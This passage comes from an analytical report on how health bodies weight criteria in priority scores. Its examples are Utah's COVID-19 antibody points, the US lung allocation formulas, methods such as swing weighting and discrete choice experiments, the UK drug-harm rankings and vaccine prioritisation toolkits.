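If equal points stood for equal increases in risk, being 40 years older would also raise a patient's chance of going into hospital by only 35 to 50%, which is hard to believe. In the figures ACIP saw in 2020, the COVID-19 death rate was about ten times as high at ages 65 to 79 as at ages 35 to 54. Those figures cover deaths in the whole population, and some of the difference comes from illnesses that earn their own points in Utah. Even so, race probably had too many points or age too few.

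The revised rules also suggest that age was given too few points. An unvaccinated 76-year-old with no other risk factors scores 4, two points short of the new threshold, but the January guidelines made every unvaccinated patient aged 75 or over eligible for the treatment regardless of score. The committee would have had less need for this exception if points had risen faster with age.

A single category for race was also crude. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* gives updated estimates of the extra risk of hospitalization, which ranged from at least 40% for Latino patients to at least 130% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, with Asian Americans (50%) and Indigenous people (80%) in between. In risk scores of this kind, each point usually multiplies the estimated risk by the same factor. If two points were right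 for a 40% increase, a 130% increase would need about five.

Better data can correct these faults. It can also correct the list of illnesses, which gives separate points for high blood pressure, coronary artery disease, heart failure and irregular heartbeat, although one patient may well have all four. A statistician can estimate how much risk each diagnosis adds once the others are known and set the points accordingly, whereas nobody can prove that four related criteria are too many in a committee's list of values.

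### The legal and ethical objections

In January 2022, the Fox News host Tucker Carlson attacked Utah's formula for giving two points to patients who were not white and only one for congestive heart failure. He described the points correctly but falsely claimed that the state was punishing white people. Two days later, America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, threatened to sue over the points for race and ethnicity but, like Carlson, did not object to the point the formula gave men.

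Hudachko replied that nobody qualified automatically because of race, which was true, since race alone gave only 2 points. But under the threshold that officials had proposed in October, every unvaccinated Hispanic man or boy aged 16 or over would have qualified without any medical condition, with 1 point for age, 1 for sex and 2 for ethnicity. The officials' slides used this as an example.

On 21 January, Utah announced it was removing both race and sex because of "legal concerns". It didn't name the law but mentioned federal rules on classifying people and new guidance from the National Institutes of Health. American courts generally demand a stronger justification for treating people differently by race than by sex. Hudachko also said the link between sex and hospital admission was weaker in the latest data. The link with race had become stronger, so a loss of predictive value can't explain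 why Utah dropped the race points.

Minnesota also gave two points to patients who were Black, Indigenous or from other minorities, and it too removed them in January 2022.

Race points face a serious ethical objection even when they improve predictions. Race stands in for other causes of severe illness, such as crowded housing or late access to a doctor, and people of the same race differ widely in these. A wealthy Hispanic patient with a good doctor gets the two points denied to a white patient in a crowded flat. Measuring such causes directly would be fairer, but it would take longer, and antibodies work only in the first days of illness. If a state drops race without replacing it, its scores leave out the extra risk.

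The January guidelines did that. They still report a significantly higher risk of hospital admission among "certain race and ethnicity groups", but the score has no item for race or ethnicity. Leaving out a known predictor is also a value judgement, and a defensible one if the state thinks equal treatment by race matters more than a better estimate of risk. But after the change, Utah could no longer describe the score simply as its best estimate of who would benefit most.

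The state said it would instead put treatments in places that minority communities could reach easily, but it did not say where. This could help patients who would otherwise miss the short treatment window, but it would not help a patient who reached a clinic in time with a score of 5.5.

Massachusetts took a different approach to allocating antibodies. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes a reserve system, adopted by the Mass General Brigham hospitals, that sets aside shares of the supply and sorts patients into tiers. The first tier includes anyone who is 65 or over or has a body mass index of at least 35. With this rule, nobody has to specify how many years of age are worth one unit of body mass index. But the rule ignores differences within a tier, so a 66-year-old of normal weight ranks level with an 85-year-old with severe obesity. The size of each reserve is still a value judgement,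 but a committee can state and debate it directly instead of leaving it implicit in each patient's points.

### Donor lungs and the score of 2005

US transplant policy combines estimates of risk and judgements of value in a single score. Before 2005, donor lungs went mainly to the patients who had waited longest, so some patients died while healthier people ahead of them got transplants. In May 2005, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national rules for sharing organs, introduced the lung allocation score.

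Statistical models estimate two numbers for each patient. U is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and S is the number of days they can expect to live during the first year after one. Both run from 0 to 365. The score is

100 × (S − 2U + 730) / 1095

The constants only convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100. A patient who would die at once without new lungs and would certainly survive the year with them scores 100. Urgency has twice the weight of survival after transplant, so one day less of expected life on the waiting list raises the score as much as two more days of expected life after the operation.

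The factor of 2 came from combining two aims, benefit and urgency. The benefit of a transplant is S − U, the number of days it adds in the first year. The designers represented urgency by subtracting U again. Giving these aims equal weight produces S − U − U, or S − 2U. The formula can therefore be described as weighting benefit and urgency equally or as weighting urgency twice as much as survival, and the description people hear may well affect whether they think the score is fair.

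The factor can decide who gets the lungs, as this invented example shows.

| Patient | U, days without a transplant | S, days with one | Score | Days gained, S − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 240 | 70.3 | 140 |
| Y | 160 | 340 | 68.5 | 180 |

X ranks first, although the transplant would give Y 40 more days in the first year. If OPTN ranked patients by benefit alone, Y would come first. Doctors can check the estimates of U and S against what happens to patients, but not the weight of 2, which reflects the view that people closest to death have a special claim, even when someone else would gain more.

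The seemingly technical one-year limit was another value judgement, because a patient likely to live for 15 years after surgery could score no higher on survival than one likely to live for just over a year.

### The composite score of 2023

In March 2023, OPTN replaced this formula with a composite score. Lungs were the first organ to move to such a score, and OPTN planned similar ones for kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts. The lung score is the sum of the points below.

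| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency, from expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the waiting list | 20 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Immune sensitivity to many donors | 5 |
| Travel and distance between donor and patient | 10 |

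Only the first two criteria estimate how long a patient will live. The points for children and past donors reflect a judgement about who deserves priority. The points for blood type, height and immune sensitivity help patients who cannot accept many of the available lungs. The points for distance favour transplants that are easier to carry out.

To choose the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, asking patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the criteria in pairs. Its lung committee then considered the answers alongside computer simulations of how different weights would affect deaths and access to transplants, but it still had to use its own judgment to make the final choice.

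Urgency and survival now each have a maximum of 25 points, but a day of life may not count equally on both, because urgency covers one year and survival covers five. If points rose in a straight line on each, one day less of expected life on the waiting list would be worth 25/365 of a point, and one extra day after the transplant would be worth 25/1825, a fifth as much.

Some patients moved up by design. Children gained most, because they receive 20 points, four-fifths of the maximum for urgency. Short patients, whose chests can't hold large lungs, also gained, as did people with immune sensitivity and very ill patients living far from a donor. The old system offered lungs first to patients within a fixed distance of the donor's hospital, so a patient just outside the circle could rank below a much healthier one inside it. Under the composite score, greater distance lowers a patient's score,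 but patients within a fixed distance no longer automatically come first.

Patients with blood type O moved down the ranking, which OPTN had not intended. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which kept many of these lungs for type O patients. The composite score replaced that priority with points, but type O patients got too few extra points to make up for the added competition. Their transplant rate fell after the launch, and OPTN gave them more points in September 2023.

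This correction shows that data can help set points even when the points express a value. Whether type O patients should have the same chance of a transplant as everyone else is a question of fairness, which transplant records cannot settle. But once OPTN had accepted that aim, the records could show that the points were too low to achieve it.

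## How are weights set, and do different methods agree?

OPTN weighted the criteria in its lung score by asking people to compare them in pairs. Other health bodies ask for ratings, or infer weights from people's choices between hypothetical options. The methods used vary by field. Of the 19 studies in *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context*, nine used direct rating and only one used swing weighting. But swing weighting appeared in 18 of the 22 studies of drugs' benefits and risks in *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis in evaluating the value*. The analytic hierarchy process was the most common method in *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies*, a 2025 review.

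### Direct rating

In direct rating, each member rates the importance of every criterion, often from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The analyst then rescales the ratings to sum to 1. The method requires one answer per criterion and no software. It assumes that people can say how important a criterion is without knowing how much the options differ on it.

Suppose a district is choosing between two clinic sites. Site A costs £100,000 a year to run and is 60 minutes from the average patient. Site B costs £101,000 and is 10 minutes away. When asked how important the criteria are, a panel member says cost matters twice as much as travel time, so cost gets a weight of 2/3 and travel time gets 1/3. If the better site on each criterion scores 100 and the worse site scores 0, A wins by 67 to 33. The average patient then travels 50 minutes further to save the district £1,000 a year.

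The member probably didn't mean that. With these ranges, a weight of 2/3 makes £1,000 count as much as 100 minutes of travel. If the costs had ranged from £100,000 to £300,000, the same answer would have made £1,000 count as much as half a minute of travel. Without the ranges, neither "cost is twice as important" nor "the criteria have equal weight" has a clear meaning.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the member compares the value of moving each criterion from its worst level to its best. The analyst describes an imaginary site that is worst on both criteria, costing £101,000 and 60 minutes away, and asks which criterion the member would most like to move to its best level. The member chooses travel time, which gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the other improvement is worth by comparison. If saving £1,000 is worth 5 points, the weights are 100/105 and 5/105,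 or about 0.95 and 0.05, and site B ranks first by a wide margin.

The method assumes that people can judge ratios, so that 50 points means half as valuable as 100. It also assumes that they keep the ranges in mind while answering, instead of going back to their general sense of what matters.

A related method, the simple multiattribute rating technique (SMART), starts with the least important criterion and works upwards, and each answer builds on the last. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* warns that one bad answer can then distort the whole set of weights.

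### The analytic hierarchy process

In Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, members compare criteria in pairs, just as they compare options. They use a scale on which 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately greater, 5 strongly greater, 7 very strongly greater and 9 extremely greater (*Identification and prioritization of barriers to the implementation of an asset management*). Someone who calls deaths averted "moderately" more important than feasibility has therefore given them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, perhaps without realising it.

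With three or more criteria, the answers may conflict. Suppose a member says that deaths averted matters twice as much as feasibility, feasibility twice as much as equity, and deaths averted eight times as much as equity. The first two answers imply that the last ratio should be four. The analyst puts the ratios in a table and calculates its principal eigenvector, which is used as the best compromise set of weights. With three criteria, the analyst can do this by multiplying the three ratios in each criterion's row (including its ratio of 1 to itself), taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three. The weights are 0.64 for deaths averted, 0.26 for feasibility and 0.10 for equity. Consistent answers of two, two and four would have given 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

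The analyst also calculates a consistency ratio, described in *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities*, and usually accepts values up to 0.10. The answers above score about 0.05, so answers that contradict each other by a factor of two still pass. Even perfect consistency would not show that the weights are meaningful, because the usual question about importance doesn't mention ranges. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as criteria are added. Seven criteria need 21 comparisons, while direct rating needs 7 answers and SMART combined with swing weighting needs 12.

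### PAPRIKA and discrete choice experiments

The last two methods never ask for a number. PAPRIKA stands for "potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives". A respondent sees two imaginary options that differ on a few criteria, usually two, and says which is better. In the influenza example, the first pair might be:

- a group in which 10,000 doses avert 20 deaths and nurses can reach 40% of people within a month
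- a group in which 10,000 doses avert no deaths and nurses can reach 90%

A member who chooses the first group must value the full range of deaths averted more than the full range of feasibility. The software then lowers the first group's figure to 10 deaths averted. If the member now prefers the second group, the full range of feasibility must be worth more than half the range of deaths averted, assuming the score rises in a straight line with deaths averted. The weight on deaths averted is therefore between 0.50 and 0.67. Further questions narrow these bounds, and the software picks weights that fit all the answers.

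PAPRIKA needs fewer questions because it assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and because it skips pairs in which one option dominates the other. Participants in a 2025 survey, *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, gave PAPRIKA an average satisfaction score of 3.5 out of 5, against 2.9 for direct weighting, although they found it somewhat more complex. Their higher satisfaction is a good reason to expect people to finish the task, but it doesn't show that the resulting weights are right.

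In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), each person makes a series of choices between options that differ on several criteria at once. Nobody has to answer consistently. The analyst assumes that people usually choose the option they value more but sometimes depart from this for reasons that look random, and then finds the values that best explain the choices. In the standard model,

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

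where V is an option's total value. If the values are equal, the probability is 50%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 73%.

In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this method with 459 Dutch adults who had diabetes. Each made 12 choices between imaginary blood sugar monitors. Cutting the monthly cost from €250 to €25 raised a monitor's value by 3.65, while adding an alarm raised it by 0.30. A person with these average values would choose a €25 monitor over an otherwise identical €250 one 97% of the time, but one with an alarm over one without only 57% of the time. To get a criterion's weight, the analyst takes the difference in value between its best and worst levels and divides it by the sum of these differences for all criteria. This gives cost a weight of about 53% and the alarm about 4%.

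These weights still depend on the ranges. If the most expensive device had cost €50, cost would have had a much smaller weight. A DCE also usually needs hundreds of respondents, which makes it hard to use with a 15-member committee or for a rare disease.

### What happens when the same people use two methods?

The patients in Whichello and colleagues' study also did a swing-weighting exercise, half of them before the DCE and half after. Cost came first and precision second with both methods, but the largest weight was 14.9 times the smallest in the DCE and only 1.4 times in swing weighting, where each of the seven criteria got between 12% and 17% of the total weight.

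For three criteria, the swing exercise used a wider range than the DCE did for its devices (for example, from four finger pricks a day to none, instead of from two to none), so some difference in the weights was to be expected. But the ranges for cost and alarms were the same. The swing weights of 0.17 for cost and 0.12 for alarms imply that an alarm is worth about €160 a month, while the DCE implies about €19. Many patients were probably thinking about cost and alarms in general rather than about a saving of €225.

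This would be *range insensitivity*, the habit of giving a criterion about the same weight no matter how wide its range is. The study can't confirm it because everyone saw the same ranges. A direct test would show some people a narrow range and others a wide one, then check whether the weights changed in proportion.

Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, repeated the comparison with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The table gives the Italian weights. Those in the last column were calculated with a fixed formula using only the order in which patients ranked the improvements.

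| Improvement | DCE | Swing weighting with points | Swing weighting, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival from 10% to 40% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| Risk of extreme tiredness from 60% to 10% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Complete hair loss to none | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Risk of lasting skin problems from 40% to 10% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 24-hour infusion to treatment by mouth | 5% | 18% | 16% |

Survival ranked first every time, but the order of the other criteria changed. Italian patients ranked the form of treatment third in swing weighting and last in the discrete choice experiment (DCE).

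The differences are large enough to change which treatment ranks first. Suppose one treatment has 40% survival and the worst level on everything else, and another has 10% survival and the best level on everything else. The first scores higher with the DCE weights (63 to 37), and the second scores higher with the swing weights (67 to 33). The example is extreme, but a committee using the swing weights would give up 30 percentage points of survival to avoid side effects and infusions.

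Nearly all patients must have ranked survival first, because the ranking formula gives a patient's first choice 46% and survival averaged 43%. Disagreement between patients therefore can't explain survival's low swing weight. Patients gave each of the other four improvements about half as many points as survival. The exercise didn't discourage this, because they could give more points to hair loss without taking any from survival. Veldwijk and colleagues suspect an *equivalence bias*, a pull towards equal weights. When they asked 14 of the Italian patients to divide a fixed 100 points instead, the results came closer to the DCE, though 14 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

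The gap was even wider when the question didn't mention ranges. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 198 doctors in Anhui province. When asked to rate seven factors directly, the doctors gave each between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total, and did not rank fetal safety first. In the discrete choice experiment (DCE), the same doctors' choices gave fetal safety a reported weight of 71%. Applying the paper's own formula to its published values gives at most 65%, but both figures are more than four times any direct rating. A doctor can truthfully say that cost, effectiveness and safety are all important, and still refuse to prescribe a medicine that would significantly harm a fetus.

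### Which weights are right?

Whichello and colleagues prefer the DCE partly because it separated the criteria more clearly, and Veldwijk and colleagues also favour it for now. But a wide spread of weights isn't necessarily accurate. People who find a choice difficult may look at one or two criteria and ignore the rest, which would exaggerate the weights of the criteria they look at. In the diabetes study, every choice listed precision first and cost last, the two places where a hurried reader is most likely to look, and these two criteria were the most important. The swing exercise presented the criteria in random order and also found these two to be the most important, so position can't fully explain the result, though it may have increased their weights.

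Rezaei's experiment gives better evidence that ratings are too flat, because it had known weights to compare with, which people made too even, while theaforementioned patients and doctors had none. Some psychologists doubt that people have such weights before anyone asks for them. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* contrasts the view that people have stable preferences, which a method measures more or less well, with the view that they construct their preferences while answering. If the second view is right, two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

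The diabetes patients found their DCE easier than swing weighting, although DCEs were expected to be the harder task. They rated the DCE 4.7 and swing weighting 3.9 on a six-point scale for ease of understanding, and fewer people dropped out during the DCE. The lung cancer patients, who had instruction videos, found both methods fairly easy.

A committee doesn't have to accept the result of either method. *Balancing costs and benefits at different stages of medical innovation* describes a study in which people discussed the results of a discrete choice experiment and then gave six criteria equal weight. They may have had good reasons, but weights set this way no longer describe the trade-offs people made in the experiment.

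### The British drug rankings

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act puts illegal drugs in classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who advised the government, argued that these classes didn't reflect how harmful the drugs were. For *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs* (2007), Nutt, King and colleagues asked experts to rate 20 substances from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, three each for physical harm, dependence and social harm. Each drug's overall score was the average of its nine ratings, weighted equally. Heroin came first with about 2.8, followed by cocaine (2.3), barbiturates (2.1), street methadone (1.9) and alcohol (just under 1.9).

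Alcohol's rank depended on one criterion, the harm from injecting. Its score for that criterion is listed as "NA". Nutt and colleagues say they ignored missing values, but alcohol's published average for physical harm is about what it would be if the "NA" were counted as zero. Zero is reasonable for a drug that people don't inject, and tobacco also got 0. But leaving the criterion out for every drug would move alcohol up to third, with a score of 2.1. Injecting also affected the ratings for health-care costs, through HIV and hepatitis, so the nine criteria may have counted some of the harm twice.

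Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) published a new ranking in *Drug harms in the UK*, the year after the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt as an adviser over his views on drugs. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. They used sixteen criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others, and set the weights by swing weighting. This time alcohol ranked first. ChemistryViews reports how many points harm to users and harm to others each contributed to the scores of the top three drugs. It omits alcohol's points for harm to users, which can be found by subtracting its points for harm to others from its total.

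| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

### Did the new weights put alcohol first?

The 2010 weights totalled 0.46 for harm to users and 0.54 for harm to others. In 2007 the three social criteria had a third of the weight. These criteria are close enough to harm to others for a test, although they include accidents caused by intoxication, which can also hurt the user. The table combines each year's scores with each year's weights in turn, keeping the relative weights within each group unchanged.

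| Scores | Weight on social harm or harm to others | Heroin | Alcohol | Alcohol's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, scale 0 to 3 | 1/3 (2007) | 2.77 | 1.85 | Fifth |
| 2007, scale 0 to 3 | 0.54 (2010) | 2.70 | 1.96 | Fourth |
| 2010, scale 0 to 100 | 1/3 (2007) | 62 | 66 | First |
| 2010, scale 0 to 100 | 0.54 (2010) | 55 | 72 | First |

Alcohol ranked first in 2010 because of the new criteria and scores, and the new weights increased its lead. Applying the 2010 weights to the 2007 scores moves alcohol up only one place. With the 2007 weights, the 2010 scores still rank alcohol first, though only two points ahead of crack.

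In the 2007 ratings, alcohol scored higher than heroin only on intoxication, by 2.2 to 1.6. If intoxication keeps its weight of 1/9, no division of the remaining weight among the other eight criteria can put alcohol ahead of heroin. Even a ranking based only on the three social criteria would put heroin ahead of alcohol, by 2.5 to 2.2.

The effects of the new criteria and the new scores are harder to separate, because the experts scored the new criteria afresh. In 2007 a single rating for "other social harms" covered most of what a drug does to families and communities, and heroin got the maximum of 3.0 while alcohol got 2.4. In 2010 the experts scored injuries, crime and damage to communities separately. Dividing alcohol's 46 points for harm to others by that category's weight of 0.54 gives a score of about 85 out of 100, compared with 39 for heroin and 31 for crack.

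The same division shows how far the weight on others must fall before alcohol loses first place. On harm to users, alcohol scores about 57 (26/0.46) and crack about 80 (37/0.46). If w is the weight on harm to others, the two drugs tie when

57(1 − w) + 85w = 80(1 − w) + 31w

which gives a w of about 0.31. Because the published points are whole numbers, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.34. Below it, crack comes first. Heroin would overtake alcohol only at about 0.27. The weight on harm to others would therefore have to fall from 0.54 by more than two-fifths, to less than half the weight on harm to users. Reasonable people could hold that view, for example if they thought the law should mainly warn people about risks to themselves, but it is well away from the weights that the experts chose.

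### The critique and the reply

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, object that the 2010 scores mix two quantities. The experts mostly scored harm to users per person, but harm to others for the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 in total and GHB, a sedative and party drug, scored 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The two drugs had the same score for harm to each user, so the number of smokers affected only the score for harm to others.

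Under this objection, the weight of 0.54 reflects concern for other people but also determines how much the number of users counts. A member who wanted to rank drugs by the danger to one person would have to lower it, even if they cared a great deal about victims of drunk drivers. Measuring everything per user might well put heroin or crack first, while measuring everything for the whole country would probably keep alcohol ahead of both because it has far more users. Either ranking would be easier to interpret than the published one.

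Caulkins and colleagues also argue that adding the scores is a mistake, because dependence and harm interact. A drug that causes dependence but no other harm would be like water, and a deadly drug that nobody wants to take would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a problem, but a drug that is both deadly and addictive is. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the interaction violates preferential independence, which adding scores requires.

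Caulkins and colleagues mainly object to using any such ranking to decide which drugs to ban. Governments choose between policies, so they need to know how much harm a change in the law would cause or prevent. Banning alcohol would not remove its harms, and it would create a black market. Decisions about different drugs also affect each other. With the 2010 totals, a government that banned every drug above a threshold such as 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack. Caulkins and colleagues would instead give policymakers a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed law.

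Nutt replied that the 2007 model was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). He pointed out that every decision about a drug's class already reduces its harms to one point on a scale. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, supported him, arguing that existing drug laws were not based on evidence, so even a flawed scale would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public struggles with several scales at once, researchers should try to overcome that difficulty rather than accept it.

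Nutt is right that someone has to weigh the harms if a law has three classes, and a table without totals would hide the weights that politicians used. But his reply doesn't justify mixing harm per user with national harm. The experts could have corrected this and still produced a single ranking. A government also can't use a single scale of harm to predict what a ban would achieve.

### Whose weights should count?

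Caulkins and colleagues raise another objection that applies to any expert panel. The 2010 experts gave deaths caused directly by a drug's toxicity 80% as much weight as deaths to which the drug contributes in other ways. Pharmacologists know more than most people about how many deaths of each kind a drug causes, but they have no special knowledge of how much each kind should matter, and their values may differ from those of voters.

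Experts often set the weights. In *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model*, 163 health system experts weighted the criteria for deciding what public insurance should cover. In heart trials that combine several outcomes, small groups of clinicians have often decided how much a stroke should count relative to a death. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* describes ways to ask larger and more representative groups.

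Some researchers deliberately let only experts set the weights. In *Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, a 2026 plan for choosing research questions about image-guided cancer treatment, only specialists in the field do so, because they know the practical limits of their work. The organisers will test whether the ranking changes with the specialists' level of experience, but this can't show whether patients would choose different questions.

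Patients have the strongest claim to set the weights when the choice is between treatments for their own illness, since they live with both the benefits and the side effects. Their claim to decide alone is weaker when a health service divides money between diseases, because patients with one disease have an interest in the result and patients with other diseases may not be on the panel. The public or its elected representatives then have a better claim. Experts are still needed to score the options and explain what each range means.

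A committee that consults several groups must decide whether to combine their answers. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care held one workshop on the treatment of depression for twelve patients and another for seven professionals, and calculated weights from their comparisons (*Integrating patients views into health technology assessment*). Holding separate workshops lets a committee see where the groups disagree. Pooling all 19 people would have given the patients more influence simply because more of them came.

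Averaging can also hide disagreement within a group. Whichello and colleagues also calculated swing weights from the patients' rankings alone, with a formula that gives 37% to a person's first choice among seven criteria and 2% to the last. Each patient's weights were therefore very unequal, but the averages ranged only from 11% to 18% because different patients put different criteria first. This disagreement explains the narrow range, which Whichello and colleagues instead take as a sign that swing weighting itself produces even weights. The weights varied between patients about as much as they would have if everyone had ranked the criteria at random. Either the patients wanted very different things from a device or many of them answered carelessly, and we can't tell which from the averages.

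Averaging weights can also produce a ranking that most of the panel disagrees with. Suppose three people use the 2010 drug scores, and two of them give harm to others a weight of 0.2 while the third gives it 0.9. The first two would each rank crack first, with a score of about 71 to alcohol's 62. The average of all three weights is 0.43, which is above the threshold of 0.31, so the panel ranks alcohol first. If the panel published only the average, nobody outside it could tell that two of its three members disagreed with the result.

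## How do immunisation committees score and test their rankings today?

Many immunisation committees have traditionally judged new vaccines one at a time, and some have recommended more vaccines than their country could afford or keep cold. In March 2025, WHO's advisory group on immunisation urged committees to compare vaccines with each other instead. Several committees have since done so with a toolkit that uses very simple weights.

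### Ranking vaccines one criterion at a time

A group of consultancies and universities developed the Gates Foundation and partners' *New Vaccines' Introduction Prioritization and Sequencing Framework* in coordination with WHO, though it is often called WHO's toolkit. The committee first chooses a planning period and five to seven candidate vaccines. It then picks up to 16 criteria from a list of 71 and classes each as essential, important or other, with default weights of 3, 2 and 1. Each criterion also belongs to one of two domains, importance (such as deaths from the disease) or feasibility (such as space in cold storage).

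After staff have gathered the evidence, the members meet again and rank the vaccines on each criterion, with 1 as the best rank. A vaccine's score on a criterion is its average rank. In the toolkit's example, two of four members rank the measles-rubella vaccine first and two rank it second, so it scores 1.5. The next step is a weighted average. With scores of 2.1 for incidence, 2.7 for mortality and 1.5 for outbreak potential, and weights of 2, 2 and 1, the vaccine's importance score is

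(2 × 2.1 + 2 × 2.7 + 1 × 1.5) / 5 = 2.2

The committee plots importance against feasibility on a chart, compares the weighted results with the unweighted ones, and discusses and votes on which vaccines should have high or medium priority. It then draws up two or three possible timetables, using the immunisation programme's advice on what clinics can manage.

By using ranks, the committee avoids converting deaths and dollars to a common scale, but it loses the size of every difference. If three diseases kill 10,000, 9,900 and 50 people a year, the gap of 100 deaths counts as much as the gap of 9,850. Adding a vaccine can also reverse the order of two others, as it can with other scores that depend on which vaccines are being compared.

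WHO's *Vaccine Prioritisation and Portfolio Optimization (VPOP) Toolkit* (interim guidance, January 2026) extends the method to vaccines already in use. A country might use it to decide whether to switch to a cheaper product or give fewer doses. The committee chooses up to ten criteria for each question, may weight them, and ranks the options on each criterion. WHO expects feasibility to carry more weight in these decisions than in those about new vaccines.

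Such questions often have only two options, which makes ranks lose even more information. If the members agree on which option is better on each criterion, the winner is the one that leads on criteria with more than half the total weight, however small its leads are, so a saving of $10 million counts the same as one of $10,000. WHO tells committees to interpret the result instead of applying it mechanically, and to record their reasons if they adjust it. That gives members a chance to notice a trivial lead, but the workshop agenda doesn't include recalculating the result with other weights.

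### Who sets the weights?

The toolkit's developers and the experts they consulted had already sorted the 71 criteria into the three classes. They considered how important each criterion was, whether data were likely to exist, and how well it distinguished between vaccines. A very important criterion can therefore get a low weight because data are scarce. Committees can change the classes and the weights.

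Iran's committee used the toolkit in 2025 to plan the next five years, as Fotouhi, Younesian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Application of the WHO new vaccine introduction prioritisation and sequencing framework*. When members voted on which criteria to include, 80% chose long-term complications of the disease, which got a weight of 1. Only 30% chose the acceptability of the vaccination schedule, which got a weight of 3. A mismatch this large suggests that the weights came more from the toolkit than from the members, although a vote to include a criterion doesn't measure its importance.

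Ethiopia's committee chose 13 criteria, according to Memirie, Teka and colleagues (2025) in *Prioritization of future new vaccines introduction*. It gave the incidence of a disease a weight of 3 and mortality a weight of 2, so new cases counted for more than deaths.

In other exercises, participants set the weights themselves. Uganda's committee tried the software SMART Vaccines, since renamed PriorityVax, in which each member weighted four criteria. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, asked its scientific advisers for swing weights. In Tunisia, researchers had 60 doctors use PAPRIKA to weight criteria for ranking people for COVID-19 vaccination.

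### Did first place depend on the weights?

Ethiopia's committee ranked six vaccines and placed the hexavalent vaccine, a single injection against six diseases, first. Memirie and colleagues report no test of other weights, but these can be tested simply using their published averages. The test leaves out one criterion on which the vaccines did not differ. Under the committee's weights for the other criteria, the importance domain has 65% of the total weight. The last column below instead gives each domain half. Lower figures are better.

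| Vaccine | Importance | Feasibility | Combined, importance 65% | Combined, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexavalent | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Measles-rubella | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| Meningococcal | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.12 | 4.30 |
| Cholera | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.32 | 4.15 |
| Typhoid | 5.1 | 2.9 | 4.33 | 4.00 |

The hexavalent vaccine leads in both domains, so it comes first however the committee divides the weight between them. The RSV vaccine drops from fourth place to last when each domain has half the weight. The committee gave RSV medium priority and planned it for 2028 to 2030, while cholera and typhoid got low priority. On these averages, RSV ranks above those two only if importance has at least 59% of the weight. The committee also had a reason outside the scores for placing cholera low, since Ethiopia will keep using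 that vaccine in outbreaks.

The Iranian result is similar. The committee ranked six vaccines on 17 criteria, and the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, came first in both domains. One domain, importance, had two-thirds of the total weight. If the two domains had equal weight, the whooping cough vaccine would overtake the chickenpox vaccine for fourth place. The members evidently didn't treat the totals as final, since they put chickenpox in the lowest priority group and left it out of the five-year plan, although it was narrowly ahead of whooping cough in the combined ranking.

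The HPV vaccine came first overall even though its average rank on deaths was about 5 out of 6, compared with 1.4 for the pneumococcal vaccine for high-risk groups. Its high ranks on effectiveness, lasting protection and other criteria made up for this. With the other weights unchanged, the weight on deaths would have to rise from 3 to roughly 11 for the pneumococcal vaccine to come first overall, but only to about 6 for it to come first on importance alone. A committee member who thought deaths should count double could therefore reasonably dispute which vaccine was more important, but HPV would still lead overall because it was easier to introduce.

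The Sabin Vaccine Institute's *Prioritization of New Vaccines* gives Uganda's scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation. In the table below, the first column of totals uses equal weights. The second uses the core members' average weights, which were 36% for the severity of the disease, 31% for economics, 19% for the benefit to the population and 14% for programme and policy. The last column tests the effect of raising programme and policy to 30% and reducing the other three weights in proportion. Higher totals are better.

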